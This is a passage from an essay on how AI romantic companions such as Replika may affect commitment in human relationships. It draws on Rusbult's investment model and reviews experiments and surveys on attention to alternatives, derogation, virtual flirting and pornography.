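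This leaves out the companion's most unusual feature, which is that he can use it without leaving his wife. If she already provides most of what it offers, using it might add only half a point to his marriage, bringing it to 6.5, and the marriage's lead would still be smaller than before. But if the companion meets needs that his wife does not, it might add 2 points to the marriage, just as it does to single life. That would bring the marriage to 8 and make its lead larger than it was at the start.

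The theory therefore predicts harm mainly when a companion duplicates what the partner provides. A companion that fills a gap could make it easier to stay in the relationship, if we ignore any effect on how the user judges the partner. Many partnered users say their companion fills a gap, though that is also the more comfortable thing to believe.

Leaving a partner puts investments such as a home, children and shared friends at risk, but chatting with a companion in the evenings does not. People may therefore start using a companion even when they are too committed to their partner to have an affair. Any loss of commitment might then show up as less willingness to forgive or compromise, long before anyone considers separating.

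Lower dependence on a partner can be good when the partner is abusive. Rusbult's work with women at a shelter suggests that better alternatives help people leave abusive partners. One woman in the New York Magazine article uses her AI boyfriend to cope with a real boyfriend who is verbally abusive. But a companion that makes abuse more bearable could also lead someone to put up with it for longer.

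### Commitment to the AI itself

Rusbult's model also works for commitment to jobs, sports and public policies, so it could also apply to software. Ray Djufril, Jessica Frampton and Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick tested the idea in *Love, marriage, pregnancy* (2025), according to Petrova's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children* (2025). They asked 29 people aged 16 to 72, mostly men, who were in romantic relationships with Replika to answer open questions in writing.

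The answers fit all three parts of the model. Users were satisfied because Replika met needs that people in their lives did not. A 54-year-old man said it filled a gap that his wife no longer regularly filled. Users often thought poorly of the human alternatives, and one woman said that Replika made her feel valued in a way her exes never had. They had also invested a great deal in the relationship through role-played weddings and pregnancies, edited couple photos and secrets they had told no one else.

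An AI companion still carries a small risk of rejection, which can come from the company that runs it. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had been flirting the day before now changed the subject. One 62-year-old man compared it to a loved one saying "let's just be friends."

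Many of the 29 users stayed loyal. They blamed the developers and saw their companion as a fellow victim, and one remembered that period as a time when his companion needed his support. A 28-year-old woman said that leaving over "some hiccups" would not be real love. Researchers take this kind of forbearance as a sign of commitment in human couples. But Djufril and colleagues recruited from Replika communities on Facebook and Reddit, where people who had quit in disgust were less likely to remain.

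The reaction extended well beyond these 29 people. De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika in January and February 2023. Before the change, there were 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterward, there were 60 positive and 141 negative. Some users were probably angry at losing a feature they had paid for, but many described grief. In late March, Luka let existing users restore their old companions.

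Other evidence points to investment. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which develops a questionnaire about emotional bonds with AI, describes users who comfort the AI when it displays distress and turn to it when they are distressed themselves. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, 29.9% reported using their companion for more than six months. Such communities attract enthusiasts, so the figure is weak evidence of how long the typical user stays.

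Commitment to a companion matters for couples because it makes the companion harder to give up. A user who gave one up after two years because their spouse objected would lose a long history of conversations and a character shaped to their taste. But commitment to a companion doesn't have to reduce commitment to a partner. People can be committed to both a spouse and a demanding job, and some of the Replika users described loving both their partner and their AI.

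### Single people

For single people, a companion competes with looking for a partner. In the example above, single life is worth 3 and searching is worth 3.8, so it pays to search. A companion raises the value of single life to 5, and it is also there to fall back on if the search fails:

0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5 − 1 = 5.2

With the companion, the person is better off whether or not they search, but searching is worth only 0.2 points more than not searching. If the chance of finding a partner fell from 30% to 25%, searching would be worth the trouble only without the companion. People who expect dating to be hard for them would be the most likely to give up.

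A companion could also make someone better at dating. If practice and confidence raised the chance of success to 40%, searching would be worth 5.6, and the incentive to search would rise from 0.2 to 0.6.

Jia-Lin Zhao and colleagues found signs of both effects in a survey of 503 Chinese adults who had been in a romantic relationship with a virtual character in the past year. *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* (Dolan, 2025) describes the study. Most recruitment began with players of romance games such as *Light and Night*, who talk with characters and follow storylines. The participants reported how much time they spent with their character, how the relationship felt and whether they intended to marry a real person.

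People who spent more time with their character felt closer to it and found the relationship more authentic. Closeness, authenticity and wishing that the character were real were all associated with weaker intentions to marry. But people who spent more time with their character also reported more enjoyment and a greater sense of competence, which were associated with more favorable attitudes toward marriage and feeling more able to achieve it. The players most absorbed in the game were more likely to endorse traditional views of marriage, perhaps because the stories in these games often follow conventional romantic scripts. The researchers had expected absorption to loosen players' ties to social norms. Several of the associations, including the one between closeness and weaker intentions to marry, were stronger for men.

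Whether virtual romance raises or lowers the wish to marry may therefore depend on what a person gets from it. The survey questioned people only once, so some may have been drawn to virtual partners because they already had little interest in marriage, rather than losing interest because of them. Compared with a scripted game, a chatbot that will talk about anything may meet more of the need for closeness that went with weaker intentions to marry. Some single people, though, treat a companion as a stopgap, like the woman mentioned earlier who ended her relationship with an AI after finding a human partner.

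### Is it a rival or a pastime?

The strongest objection to counting an AI companion as an alternative to a partner is that it resembles a video game or pornography more than another lover. Hobbies, pets and novels also meet needs outside a relationship, and under a loose reading of Rusbult's definition they would all be alternatives. Hardly anyone thinks that a husband's love of fishing makes him less committed, unless it keeps him away from home too much. Users know that a chatbot isn't a person, and some of their romantic roleplay is closer to writing a story than to dating.

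This is probably right about most users. Romantic roleplay is common on Character.AI, but few users there describe their chatbot as a partner. There is little reason to expect the theory of alternatives to apply to people who treat the roleplay as fiction, although the hobby could still take up time.

The objection is weaker for people who do form a bond. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing their companion, a pet, and their favorite app, car, brand, voice assistant and game character. Users expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika as at losing their favorite app (74.9 and 75.4 out of 100), but they expected to mourn Replika more than any of the other products. Only losing a pet scored higher on mourning (74.8, against 64.0 for Replika). If Replika were only a pastime to them, they should have expected to mourn it about as much as a game character.

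Whether an AI companion is comparable to pornography also depends on the kind of pornography. A companion responds to one person and keeps a record of what they have said, which makes it more like a paid live performer than a recorded video that is the same for every viewer. *Beyond the Transaction*, a study of relationships between cam models and their customers, measures satisfaction, investment and alternatives with questions from Rusbult's scale, on the assumption that people can become committed even when one side is being paid. The same questions could separate the two kinds of companion user. Someone who reports having put a great deal into the companion, and expects to lose it if they stop, has more than a pastime, even if they call it one. How real the companion seems to them may also matter.

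## Noticing alternatives and resisting them

An alternative can weaken someone's commitment only if they notice it and it appeals to them. People in committed relationships tend to look away from attractive strangers and to rate them as less attractive than single people do. These habits may help explain why couples last even though both partners keep meeting other people they could be with. The habits might not work against an AI companion, because people don't have to look for something that is already on their phone and may not think of a chatbot as a rival.

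### Looking at and thinking about other people

In 1997, the psychologist Rowland Miller gave people in relationships slides that included attractive members of the opposite sex, and let them decide how long to look. According to *Forbidden fruit*, a later paper on attention to alternatives, those who spent less time on these pictures reported more satisfaction, commitment and investment, and were less likely to have broken up two months later. The time people spent looking predicted breakups better than their own ratings of their satisfaction and commitment.

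One possible reason is that people can overrate their relationship in a questionnaire, deliberately or not, without realizing that their viewing time is also evidence about it. But Miller's result doesn't show that looking at attractive people causes breakups, since someone who is already thinking of leaving has more reason to look. *Forbidden fruit* also proposes that paying less attention to attractive people can backfire when circumstances impose the limit, rather than the person choosing it.

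Alternative monitoring means thinking about or watching for other possible partners in everyday life while in a relationship. There were good reasons to expect it to precede affairs and breakups, but the evidence was unclear when Ritchie (2019) studied the question in a doctoral dissertation. *Study finds a psychological phenomenon called “alternative monitoring” predicts infidelity and break-up* (Ellwood, 2021) describes the study that Lane Ritchie and three colleagues later published.

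Ritchie and colleagues used data on 507 women and 272 men aged 18 to 34, all unmarried and in heterosexual relationships, who answered questionnaires in eight waves over four years. One item asked whether they thought a lot about what it would be like to marry or date someone else. People who had been unfaithful and people who had broken up without being unfaithful both thought more about other partners than people who had stayed together and been faithful. Among those who cheated, these thoughts rose more steeply in the period before the infidelity, while among those who stayed faithful they fell slightly.

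Because the rise came first, the infidelity cannot have caused it. But someone who has met an attractive colleague will naturally think more about being with someone else, so the higher scores may reflect the beginning of an affair rather than a habit that led to one. Ritchie and colleagues also did not measure how uncertain people were about their commitment, and that uncertainty could have led to both the monitoring and the infidelity. Nobody in the study was married, so the pattern may differ in longer relationships.

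### How committed people resist temptation

One way people resist alternatives is by not paying attention to them. Maner, Gailliot and Miller (2009), in *The implicit cognition of relationship maintenance*, tested whether this happens too quickly to be deliberate. (This is Saul Miller, not the Miller who ran the slide study.) They showed 120 heterosexual students faces one at a time, each in one part of a screen for half a second. As the face disappeared, a circle or a square appeared, usually somewhere else, and the student pressed a key to identify it. A slow answer meant the student's attention was still on the face. Before each face, a word flashed for 40 milliseconds, which is barely long enough to see. Some students got words such as "kiss" and "lust," and others got neutral words such as "talk" and "floor."

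After neutral words, committed and single students took about equally long to turn away from attractive faces of the opposite sex. After romantic words, single students took longer to turn away but committed students did not, and the gap between the groups was significant. In a second experiment with 160 students, Maner and colleagues hid the romantic words in a sentence puzzle. The pattern was the same, but the key test fell just short of statistical significance. The differences were all under a tenth of a second, and the two experiments included only 36 and 50 committed students.

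If the finding is right, committed people notice attractive strangers as much as anyone else until something puts love or sex on their mind. Thinking about love for a partner also seems to reduce this attention. *Manipulation of Self-Expansion Alters Responses to Attractive Alternative Partners* describes an experiment in which people who had just written about a time when they felt strong love for their partner paid less attention to attractive faces than people who had written about a time when they were very happy. Across eight studies, Pond, Deckman and colleagues report that people with an avoidant attachment style, who are uncomfortable with closeness, were less committed than others, paid more attention to attractive alternatives and were more often unfaithful.

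The second defense is derogation, the tendency of committed people to judge tempting others as less attractive than uncommitted people do. Johnson and Rusbult's *Resisting Temptation* (1989) reported three studies of it. The first went back to the 34 dating students Rusbult had followed for seven months in her 1983 study, this time separating their ratings of other possible partners from their ratings of being single. Students who stayed with their partner and students who left both began by rating other possible partners at about 5 on a nine-point scale. By the end, the average was 2.56 among those who stayed and 5.68 among those who left. Ratings of being single did not fall significantly.

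In the second study, Johnson and Rusbult told 278 University of Kentucky students, all dating someone, that a professor was planning a campus dating service. Each student rated one supposed applicant from a photograph and a form. The form was always the same, but the person in the photograph was very attractive, average or unattractive. Some students gave their own opinion and learned that the service would use it to match them if they joined. Others guessed what a typical student would think.

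Commitment made the biggest difference when the applicant was very attractive and the students were rating for themselves. Johnson and Rusbult estimated that, under those conditions, the least committed students would rate their satisfaction in a relationship with the applicant at 6.44 out of 9, and the most committed at 3.49. The most committed students gave almost the same rating to an unattractive applicant (3.68). Johnson and Rusbult acknowledged that committed students might have marked the applicant down on purpose so that the service would not match them.

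The third study used a story like the one in Rusbult's 1980 experiment. In it, 76 students imagined that Sarah has been dating Robert for three months when an extremely attractive stranger looks at her across a room. Students who read that Sarah was committed to Robert rated their attraction to the stranger at 2.56 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for those who read that she was uncommitted. Only this study of the three varied commitment directly, but students in the uncommitted group also read that dating different people would be more fulfilling, which comes close to telling them to be interested in the stranger.

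Johnson and Rusbult tested two explanations for derogation. One is that a good relationship raises people's expectations, so strangers fall short. The other is that attraction to someone else conflicts with being a loyal partner, and people ease the conflict by finding fault with that person. Derogation should depend mostly on satisfaction if the first explanation is right, and mostly on commitment if the second is. Commitment mattered more in all three studies. The second explanation also implies that people derogate only alternatives that make them feel a conflict.

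Later work supports this. *How attractive are your options* found that people in relationships and single people gave similar ratings to older people of the opposite sex and to young people of their own sex, and differed only on young people of the opposite sex. Rutgers' *Perceptual downgrading of attractive, alternative partners may keep the committed from temptation* describes research by Shana Cole and colleagues in which committed people saw possible partners as less attractive than other people did, especially if they saw the person as a threat to their relationship.

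The psychologist John Lydon and his colleagues extended this idea by proposing that derogation is strongest when the threat matches the person's commitment. Very committed people have no reason to respond to a weak threat, and weakly committed people may not want to resist a strong one. The team found that highly committed people derogated an attractive person most when they had heard that this person was interested in dating them (summarized in Lee and O'Sullivan, 2019, *Walk the Line*).

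### How well the defenses work

It is fairly well established that people in relationships rate possible partners lower than single people do. It is less certain that they are derogating anyone, because single people might be exaggerating how attractive others are. Johnson and Rusbult could not settle this because they had no ratings from neutral judges. *Derogation or enhancement* added such judges and asked participants about people they knew in everyday life. It found the usual gap between coupled and single people, but exaggeration by single people explained more of it than derogation by coupled people did. Committed people may therefore have a weaker defense against alternatives than the early studies suggested. The evidence that they automatically pay less attention to attractive alternatives is thinner. It rests on small samples, and in Maner and colleagues' experiments the effect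 appeared only after participants were primed with romantic words.

Lee and O'Sullivan surveyed 287 American adults in monogamous heterosexual relationships. About 62% had felt strongly attracted to someone else during the relationship, and nearly all of them had made some effort to resist it. The questionnaire listed 24 kinds of effort in three groups: avoiding the other person, improving the relationship, and a mix of monitoring oneself and thinking badly of the other person. Compared with less committed people, more committed people put more effort into monitoring themselves and thinking badly of the other person, slightly less into improving the relationship, and about the same amount into avoiding the other person.

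Two months later, 131 of the respondents answered again. The efforts they had reported in the first survey did not predict who had been unfaithful, but only about 20 people reported infidelity at the follow-up, too few to detect a modest benefit. That number is also surprisingly high, since 15.2% reported infidelity within the past two months, while only 12.9% had reported any during their current relationship in the first survey. Some people probably answered the second question about the whole relationship, in which case the infidelity may have come before the efforts that were supposed to prevent it.

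The comparison could also make helpful efforts look useless, even with a larger sample. The people who make the most effort may be the ones who feel the strongest temptation, just as people who take the most painkillers tend to be in the most pain.

Automatic reactions may protect people better than deliberate efforts. Fradera (2018), in *While your deliberate "monogamy maintenance strategies" probably won't keep you faithful*, describes research by James McNulty and colleagues on 233 newly married couples, in which 37 people admitted to infidelity. Spouses who were much quicker to turn their attention away from attractive faces were half as likely to have been unfaithful. Spouses who rated those faces as less attractive were also more likely to be faithful. Fradera suggests that deliberate efforts may come too late, since someone who tries to talk themselves out of an attraction after a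 party may only think about it more. The estimate of "half as likely" is rough because there were only 37 cases, but this is the better evidence that the defenses matter.

### An alternative that is already on the phone

Alternative monitoring covers the thinking involved in looking for another partner. A companion user can skip the search, and some users, like Vera, never set out to find a companion. A companion may send the first message, so the user doesn't have to open the app. A companion on the user's own phone is also harder to avoid than an attractive colleague.

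The questions researchers use to measure monitoring could therefore miss companion use. Someone who spends every evening with a chatbot might truthfully answer that they never think about dating another person. They would score like a faithful and contented partner, even if they now depended much less on their human partner.

A low score could also be accurate. A person who gets attention and novelty from a chatbot might lose interest in the colleague they used to wonder about, which might make the relationship safer. Which of these is more common probably depends on how people use companions. In Willoughby and colleagues' survey, 11% of young people with partners said they often interacted with a variety of AI companions. Someone who moves between characters is unlikely to be devoted to any of them, but browsing is close to what monitoring scales are meant to measure.

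Easy access is not enough to make someone a user. About half the people in the same survey had never tried a romantic companion, though most of them presumably own a phone. Ignoring an app is a form of inattention, and it is easier than ignoring a person because the app has no feelings to hurt. This defense is more likely to fail for people who start using a chatbot for another purpose and already talk to it daily when the conversation turns romantic. If *Forbidden fruit* is right that limits people don't choose can backfire, a ban by the user's partner could make the companion more tempting.

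### When a chatbot does not seem like a rival

Johnson and Rusbult pointed out that people can happily call a remote, unattainable person attractive because such a person doesn't threaten their relationship. Many users may see a companion the same way, since it has no body and cannot ask them to move in. The derogation studies found no effect even for older people of the opposite sex, who are much more realistic rivals than a chatbot.

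*I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling* (Marigold and Logel, 2026) describes how easily a companion can enter a good marriage. Denise Marigold, a happily married relationship researcher, signed up for Replika with her husband's approval, named her companion Nate and chatted with him for several weeks. Her husband had an unusual reason to agree, since she was doing it for research. Still, many couples who would never accept weeks of flirting with a stranger might accept this as an experiment or a game.

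A companion does resemble a serious threat in one way, because it seems to return the user's interest. In Lee and O'Sullivan's survey, people whose attraction was mutual made a median of 8 kinds of effort to stay faithful, compared with 5.5 when it was not returned. A romantic companion nearly always expresses attraction. Whether this puts users on guard probably depends on whether they take it seriously. Someone who dismisses it as computer output will feel little conflict, but will also get less from the relationship. The risk is greatest for users who enjoy the affection as if it were real while telling themselves that it doesn't count.

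In Johnson and Rusbult's first study, students who stayed with their partners came to find other people less appealing, but they did not come to find being single less appealing. In terms of the investment model, an AI companion could make life without a partner more attractive. If people see the companion as part of being single rather than as another potential partner, nothing in the study suggests that commitment would make it less appealing.

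If Lydon is right that people derogate an alternative when the threat it poses matches their commitment, the most committed people should be the least likely to guard against a chatbot that seems only a mild threat. This need not do much harm, because they could lose some commitment and still be committed. The problem would be gradual change. A user who would have reacted to a chatbot's declaration of love on the first day may not react to one after three months of friendly conversation, because each step was too small to seem dangerous.

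Some users do seem to feel a conflict. An Institute for Family Studies article reports that most partnered users who regularly interact romantically with AI had not fully told their partners about it, and people often hide what they expect a partner to mind. Keeping a companion secret protects the user from an argument but doesn't make the companion less appealing.

If people derogate alternatives because they are committed, someone who becomes committed to a chatbot might even start to find fault with human partners. The Replika users Petrova describes often had a low opinion of the human alternatives, but they may have held it before they used Replika, and it could be why they wanted a companion, so this effect is only a possibility. It would be more worrying for a married user than for a single one, since the user would be finding fault with their spouse.

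### The virtual bartender experiments

*Biting the forbidden fruit* (Birnbaum, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence against these worries. It found that flirting with a virtual character made people more drawn to their own partner. The three experiments took place in Israel with people who had been in a heterosexual relationship for more than four months. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and talked to a bartender of the same gender as their partner, in a virtual bar with music and background chatter. They were randomly assigned either a bartender who flirted, by paying compliments, making eye contact and leaning closer, or one who behaved neutrally. The bartender's lines were recorded in advance, and a hidden operator chose only when to play them.

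Participants then interacted with a real person. In the first experiment, an attractive interviewer spent five to seven minutes asking them about their hobbies and views on love, and they rated the interviewer afterward. In the second, they built a pyramid of plastic cups beside an attractive stranger, who knocked over their own pyramid and asked for help. The stranger was working with the researchers and secretly timed how long the participant helped. In the third, one member of each couple met the bartender while the other watched a neutral video, and the two then spent ten minutes discussing their sex life.

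In the table, d is the gap between the two groups in standard deviations, and p is the probability of a gap at least that large if flirting made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

| Experiment | Measure | Flirtatious bartender | Neutral bartender | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (130 students) | Interviewer's sexual attractiveness (1–5) | 3.71 | 4.03 | 0.36 | 0.041 |
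| 1 | Guilt about the encounter (1–5) | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.35 | 0.048 |
| 2 (139 students) | Seconds spent helping the stranger | 11.7 | 14.8 | 0.35 | 0.044 |
| 3 (134 couples) | Desire for partner (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.25 | 0.46 | 0.009 |
| 3 | Desire for sex with someone else (1–5) | 1.83 | 2.22 | 0.32 | 0.069 |

All five results are in the same direction. An effect of 0.36 means that if you picked one person from each group at random, the one who met the flirtatious bartender would find the interviewer less attractive about 60% of the time. Participants were assigned to a bartender at random, so the flirting probably caused the differences. Surveys of companion users can't establish cause in this way.

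The effects are probably smaller than they look, however. Birnbaum and colleagues chose their sample sizes to detect an effect of 0.5 and describe the second and third experiments as somewhat underpowered. If the true effects are as large as the measured ones, each of the three tests that came out significant in the first two experiments had only slightly better than an even chance of doing so, and all three would do so about one time in seven. When small experiments succeed this often, the usual explanation is that luck inflated the measured effects.

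Some of the details are also weaker than the summary suggests. Birnbaum and colleagues expected flirting to lower ratings of the interviewer's sexual attractiveness but not of qualities such as intelligence and trustworthiness. Both sets of ratings fell, and the two drops did not differ significantly. All the strangers were of the partner's gender, so participants may have become a little cooler toward people in general, as the researchers acknowledge. The drop in desire for sex with other people was not statistically significant.

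Birnbaum and colleagues explain their results as inoculation, in which a weak threat reminds people of what they want to protect and prepares them for a stronger one, much as seeing a cake can remind a dieter of the diet. This would work with an AI companion only if the user saw it as a threat. Participants apparently saw the bartender as only a slight threat, since their average guilt was 1.26 on a scale that starts at 1. The researchers also mention a simpler explanation, that the bartender aroused people and they directed the arousal at their partner, whom they were allowed to want. This would not require any sense of threat, but it would require a partner to be there soon afterward. In the third experiment, the partner was in the next room. A user who talks to a companion while their partner is asleep or away may direct the arousal at the companion instead.

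Even if the effects are real, they may not last through months with a chosen companion. Participants did not choose the bartender, while people who set up a romantic companion have already decided they want one. The bartender also could not respond to what anyone said, and participants were told not to ask it questions, so it flirted without the attentive listening that makes people feel close to a chatbot. A research assistant stayed in the room throughout, which may have reminded participants to behave like a loyal partner, whereas users at home have more privacy.

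Participants were also young people in relationships that seem to have been going well. Even after the neutral bartender, they rated their desire for their partner at 4.25 out of 5. Birnbaum and colleagues note that people play down the appeal of attractive others only when they have the motivation and self-control. People in an unhappy relationship have less motivation, and someone who opens an app at midnight after an argument probably has little self-control left. The experiments provide little evidence about people in either situation.

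Birnbaum and colleagues do not know whether the increase in desire lasts beyond the day or whether longer involvement would have the same effect. Research on loneliness suggests that a companion that helps at first could do harm over time. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a two-year study of Replika users that combined interviews with an analysis of Reddit posts. Users found the companion supportive, but their online language showed growing signs of distress. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says that constant support makes human relationships seem more demanding by comparison, and "over time, people stop reaching out." The study was not about couples and cannot rule out that users' lives were getting worse for other reasons.

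## Judging a partner against an AI companion

An AI companion could also weaken a relationship by raising the user's comparison level, the standard they expect a relationship to meet. Someone who spends months with a chatbot that is always available and never sulks may start to expect more patience from people. They would then be less satisfied with their partner, even if the partner hadn't changed.

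An AI companion could make a partner look worse even if the user doesn't see it as a possible replacement. *How attractive are your options* argues that attractive people can harm a relationship even when they are out of reach, because a partner may look worse beside them. A husband who sees his AI companion as a pastime and would never leave his wife for it could still begin to find her a poor listener.

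### A higher standard or a better option

Suppose a woman's marriage is worth 7 to her, she expects 5, and her best alternative is worth 4. The table shows what happens if a companion raises her expectations by 1.5, raises the value of her best alternative by 1.5, or does both. The value of the marriage stays at 7 throughout.

| | Expects | Best alternative | Satisfaction | Marriage's lead over the alternative |
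|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the companion | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Higher standard | 6.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Better alternative | 5 | 5.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both | 6.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If a married woman's standard rises, she is barely content, but leaving is no more tempting, because life outside the marriage falls short of that standard too. If her alternative to the marriage improves instead, she is as happy as before but has less reason to stay.

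The higher standard could reduce her commitment even though her marriage keeps its lead over the alternatives, because satisfaction counts for more than alternatives do. Using the average weights that Rusbult and colleagues list, a fall in satisfaction of half a standard deviation predicts a fall in commitment of about 0.26 standard deviations, while an equal improvement in alternatives predicts a fall of only 0.11. If the higher standard also made her alternatives look worse by half a standard deviation, the predicted fall would be about 0.15. A companion that raises expectations could therefore reduce commitment more than one that improves the alternatives by a similar amount. As before, the weights are only a rough guide to how one person would change.

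Researchers could test whether an AI companion raises people's standards for a partner or gives them a better alternative by asking how satisfied they are with their partner and how easy it would be to separate. Higher standards should lower satisfaction, while a better alternative should make separation seem easier without changing satisfaction.

### What partnered users say

Willoughby and colleagues asked the frequent companion users in their survey, all of whom had a human partner, whether they wished their partner were more like the AI. The table shows the share who agreed.

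| Wish | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| My partner looked like my AI | 62.1% | 40.3% |
| My partner behaved like my AI | 63.3% | 52.8% |
| Conversations with my partner were like those with my AI | 70.6% | 58.5% |

More men than women agreed with each statement, and the gap was widest for looks. If these figures are for people who said they often chat with a romantic AI companion, there were about 180 men and 180 women. With groups of that size, the gap for looks is clearly statistically significant, but the gap for behavior is barely significant.

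The overall figures are less trustworthy, because the report gives one set in its summary and another in its body.

| Statement | Summary | Body |
|---|---|---|
| I wish my partner behaved more like my AI | 50% | 60% |
| I wish conversations with my partner were more like those with my AI | 56% | 68% |
| It is easier to talk about my feelings to my AI than to real people | 68% | 88% |

The summary's first two figures are lower than the figures for either sex, so they cannot be averages for the same group. They may include occasional users, since the summary refers to users in general there and the body refers to frequent users. Both passages on talking about feelings describe people who chat with a companion regularly, so that explanation does not work for them, and at least one of those two figures must be wrong.

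Even the figures in the body of the text do not quite match the breakdown by sex. Based on how many men and women in the survey often chatted with a companion, about half of these frequent users were men. Weighting the sexes equally gives 58% for behavior and 65% for conversation, but the published figures are 60% and 68%. Men would have to make up about 70% of the group for one question and nearly 80% for the other to produce those figures.

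At least half of the frequent users in this survey wished their partner behaved or talked more like the AI, and men wished it more often than women. A clear majority found the AI easier to talk to about their feelings, though it is unclear whether the share was two-thirds or nearly nine-tenths. That question compared the AI with "real people" in general, so the answers do not show that users found their own partner hard to talk to.

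None of this shows that companions raised anyone's expectations. Plenty of people who have never used a chatbot probably wish their partner were a better listener, and the survey had no comparable question for non-users. The wish may also have come first and led people to the companion. Frequent users were more likely than others to be highly satisfied with their relationship, which is the opposite of what we would expect if companions had raised their standards.

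In interviews for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of people in romantic relationships with chatbots, one participant called the AI a "soulmate" and their husband "the daily necessity." Another said that a human partner offered more companionship and the AI "a sense of love." The second person seems to want different things from each, which should make them less likely to judge a human partner on the AI's strengths. The study found that comparing the two helped some people understand their feelings and made others less tolerant of ordinary friction.

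Some young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* also said that the AI had taught them what to look for in a partner. One man realized that he wanted someone who could comfort him, which his mother had never known how to do. Another had dated a woman who did not like him talking to anyone else, and he was confused at first when his AI companion encouraged him to have a life of his own. A higher standard would have helped him in that earlier relationship. Whether higher expectations are harmful depends on whether a decent partner could meet them.

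A companion can also change how a person behaves in a relationship. One woman in the same study learned from her chatbot to tell a boyfriend when she was upset, instead of saying nothing until she exploded. That could improve a relationship and offset some rise in expectations. Another woman felt less able to comfort other people after so much one-sided validation. In a couple, that could also lower the satisfaction of the partner who doesn't use a companion.

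### The centerfold experiments

Psychologists studied a simpler version of this problem long before chatbots. Because of sensory adaptation, lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water. Douglas Kenrick and Sara Gutierres suspected that people judge beauty in the same way. The Marginalian's *Beware of Beauty Overload* (2013) quotes Kenrick's account of their first study, in which people looked at a series of either very beautiful or average-looking women and then judged another average-looking woman. Those who had just seen the beautiful women found her less attractive than the others did.

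In 1989, Kenrick, Gutierres and Goldberg tested whether looking at nude centerfolds changes how people feel about their partners. They told participants that the study was about taste in art. Some saw centerfolds of the opposite sex from magazines such as *Playboy* and *Playgirl*, and others saw abstract paintings. Everyone then rated their feelings about their partner. Men who had seen the centerfolds reported being less in love than men who had seen the paintings, while the centerfolds had little effect on women.

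This study became a standard citation for the claim that pornography harms couples, but it included only 30 men (Lehmiller, 2016, *3 Studies Refute Idea that Exposure to Sexy Centerfolds Harms Men's Relationships*). If half of them saw each set of pictures, the difference between the groups had to reach about three-quarters of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the true effect is modest, any significant result from a study that small will exaggerate it.

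Rhonda Balzarini, Kiersten Dobson, Kristi Chin and Lorne Campbell repeated the experiment three times, with advice from Kenrick. They again showed people in heterosexual relationships 16 centerfolds or 16 abstract images, but each study had at least 120 men and 90 women. Lehmiller reports that the team expected to confirm the original finding. In all three studies, men who saw the centerfolds were no less in love with or attracted to their partners than men who saw the abstract images. Together, the studies had at least 360 men, enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations about four times out of five.

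The replications were run online rather than in a laboratory, and almost three decades after the original, and both differences might matter. Balzarini suggested in an interview with PsyPost (Dolan, 2017, *Study: Exposure to pornography doesn't reduce attraction and love for romantic partners*) that nude images are now so common that a few more may no longer shift anyone's standards. If she is right, the result is weak evidence about AI companions, which are still new to most people. But she also acknowledged that the effect may be very small or not exist, which is the simpler explanation. *But What's Your Partner Up to?* (Kohut, Dobson and colleagues, 2021) cites older experiments that also failed to find it.

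Kenrick also reported that women felt less committed to their partners after seeing a series of socially dominant men. The three replications did not test this. If it is true, people compare their partners with others on the qualities they value most, and a companion's attentiveness might affect their commitment more than its looks.

### Pornography and commitment

A more recent experiment did find a contrast effect, but only in one small group. Alicia McLean randomly assigned 144 adults in relationships to watch half an hour of a pornographic, action or animated film, all about pirates. The shared theme and the action film were meant to separate the effect of sexual content from that of an exciting story. Dolan (2025) reports in *Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure* that heterosexual men rated their partners as less attractive and desirable after the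 pornography than after either of the other films. Women and people of other orientations showed no such difference.

About two-thirds of the participants were women, which leaves at most about 48 men across three films, and some of those men were not heterosexual. The study also compared many outcomes. *Do Straight Men Ruin Everything?* (Limke-McLean, 2023), a conference poster that seems to come from an earlier stage of the same project, reported that people who watched the pornography differed on seven outcomes from those who watched the action film, but not from those who watched the animation. The results changed when the analysis included only heterosexual men. A finding that depends this much on which films and participants are compared is weak evidence until a larger study replicates it.

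In-Mind's *A primer on porn and relationships* describes another small experiment, in which some participants gave up pornography for three weeks and others gave up their favorite food. Those who gave up pornography reported greater commitment to their partners afterward. Both groups had to exercise self-control, so that alone cannot explain the difference. However, people who have just given up pornography may infer from their effort that they care about their relationship, or may report what they think the researchers hope to hear.

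Surveys often link pornography use to weaker relationships. Kohut and colleagues list studies that found lower satisfaction, especially among men, as well as lower commitment, more infidelity and more breakups. But most people in couples where someone uses pornography tell researchers it has not harmed their relationship. Users may say this to defend their habit, though Kohut and colleagues found little evidence for this and some evidence that disapproval of pornography leads people to exaggerate its harm.

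Kohut and colleagues proposed that at least some of pornography's apparent harm comes from differences between partners rather than from its effects on viewers. They tested this in four samples of heterosexual couples, two of which they followed over time. People who used pornography alone were less satisfied with their relationship and sex life, but only if their partner used little or none. Couples who watched it together were more satisfied than those who did not. Differences in sex drive statistically explained the mismatch in pornography use, so a couple's sexual incompatibility may come before the pornography use.

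This could also explain why pornography seems to affect men more. In an earlier sample that Kohut and colleagues describe, more than 80% of the women who used pornography had a partner who also used it alone, compared with half of the men. Men may look more vulnerable to comparison because they are more often the only user in the couple. The same problem could affect surveys of AI companions, since most users' partners probably don't have a companion of their own. A survey that questions only one partner cannot separate the effect of the companion from the effect of the mismatch. Kohut and colleagues also followed couples over time, but they did not control who used pornography, so their study cannot settle which came first.

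### Why a companion may differ from a picture

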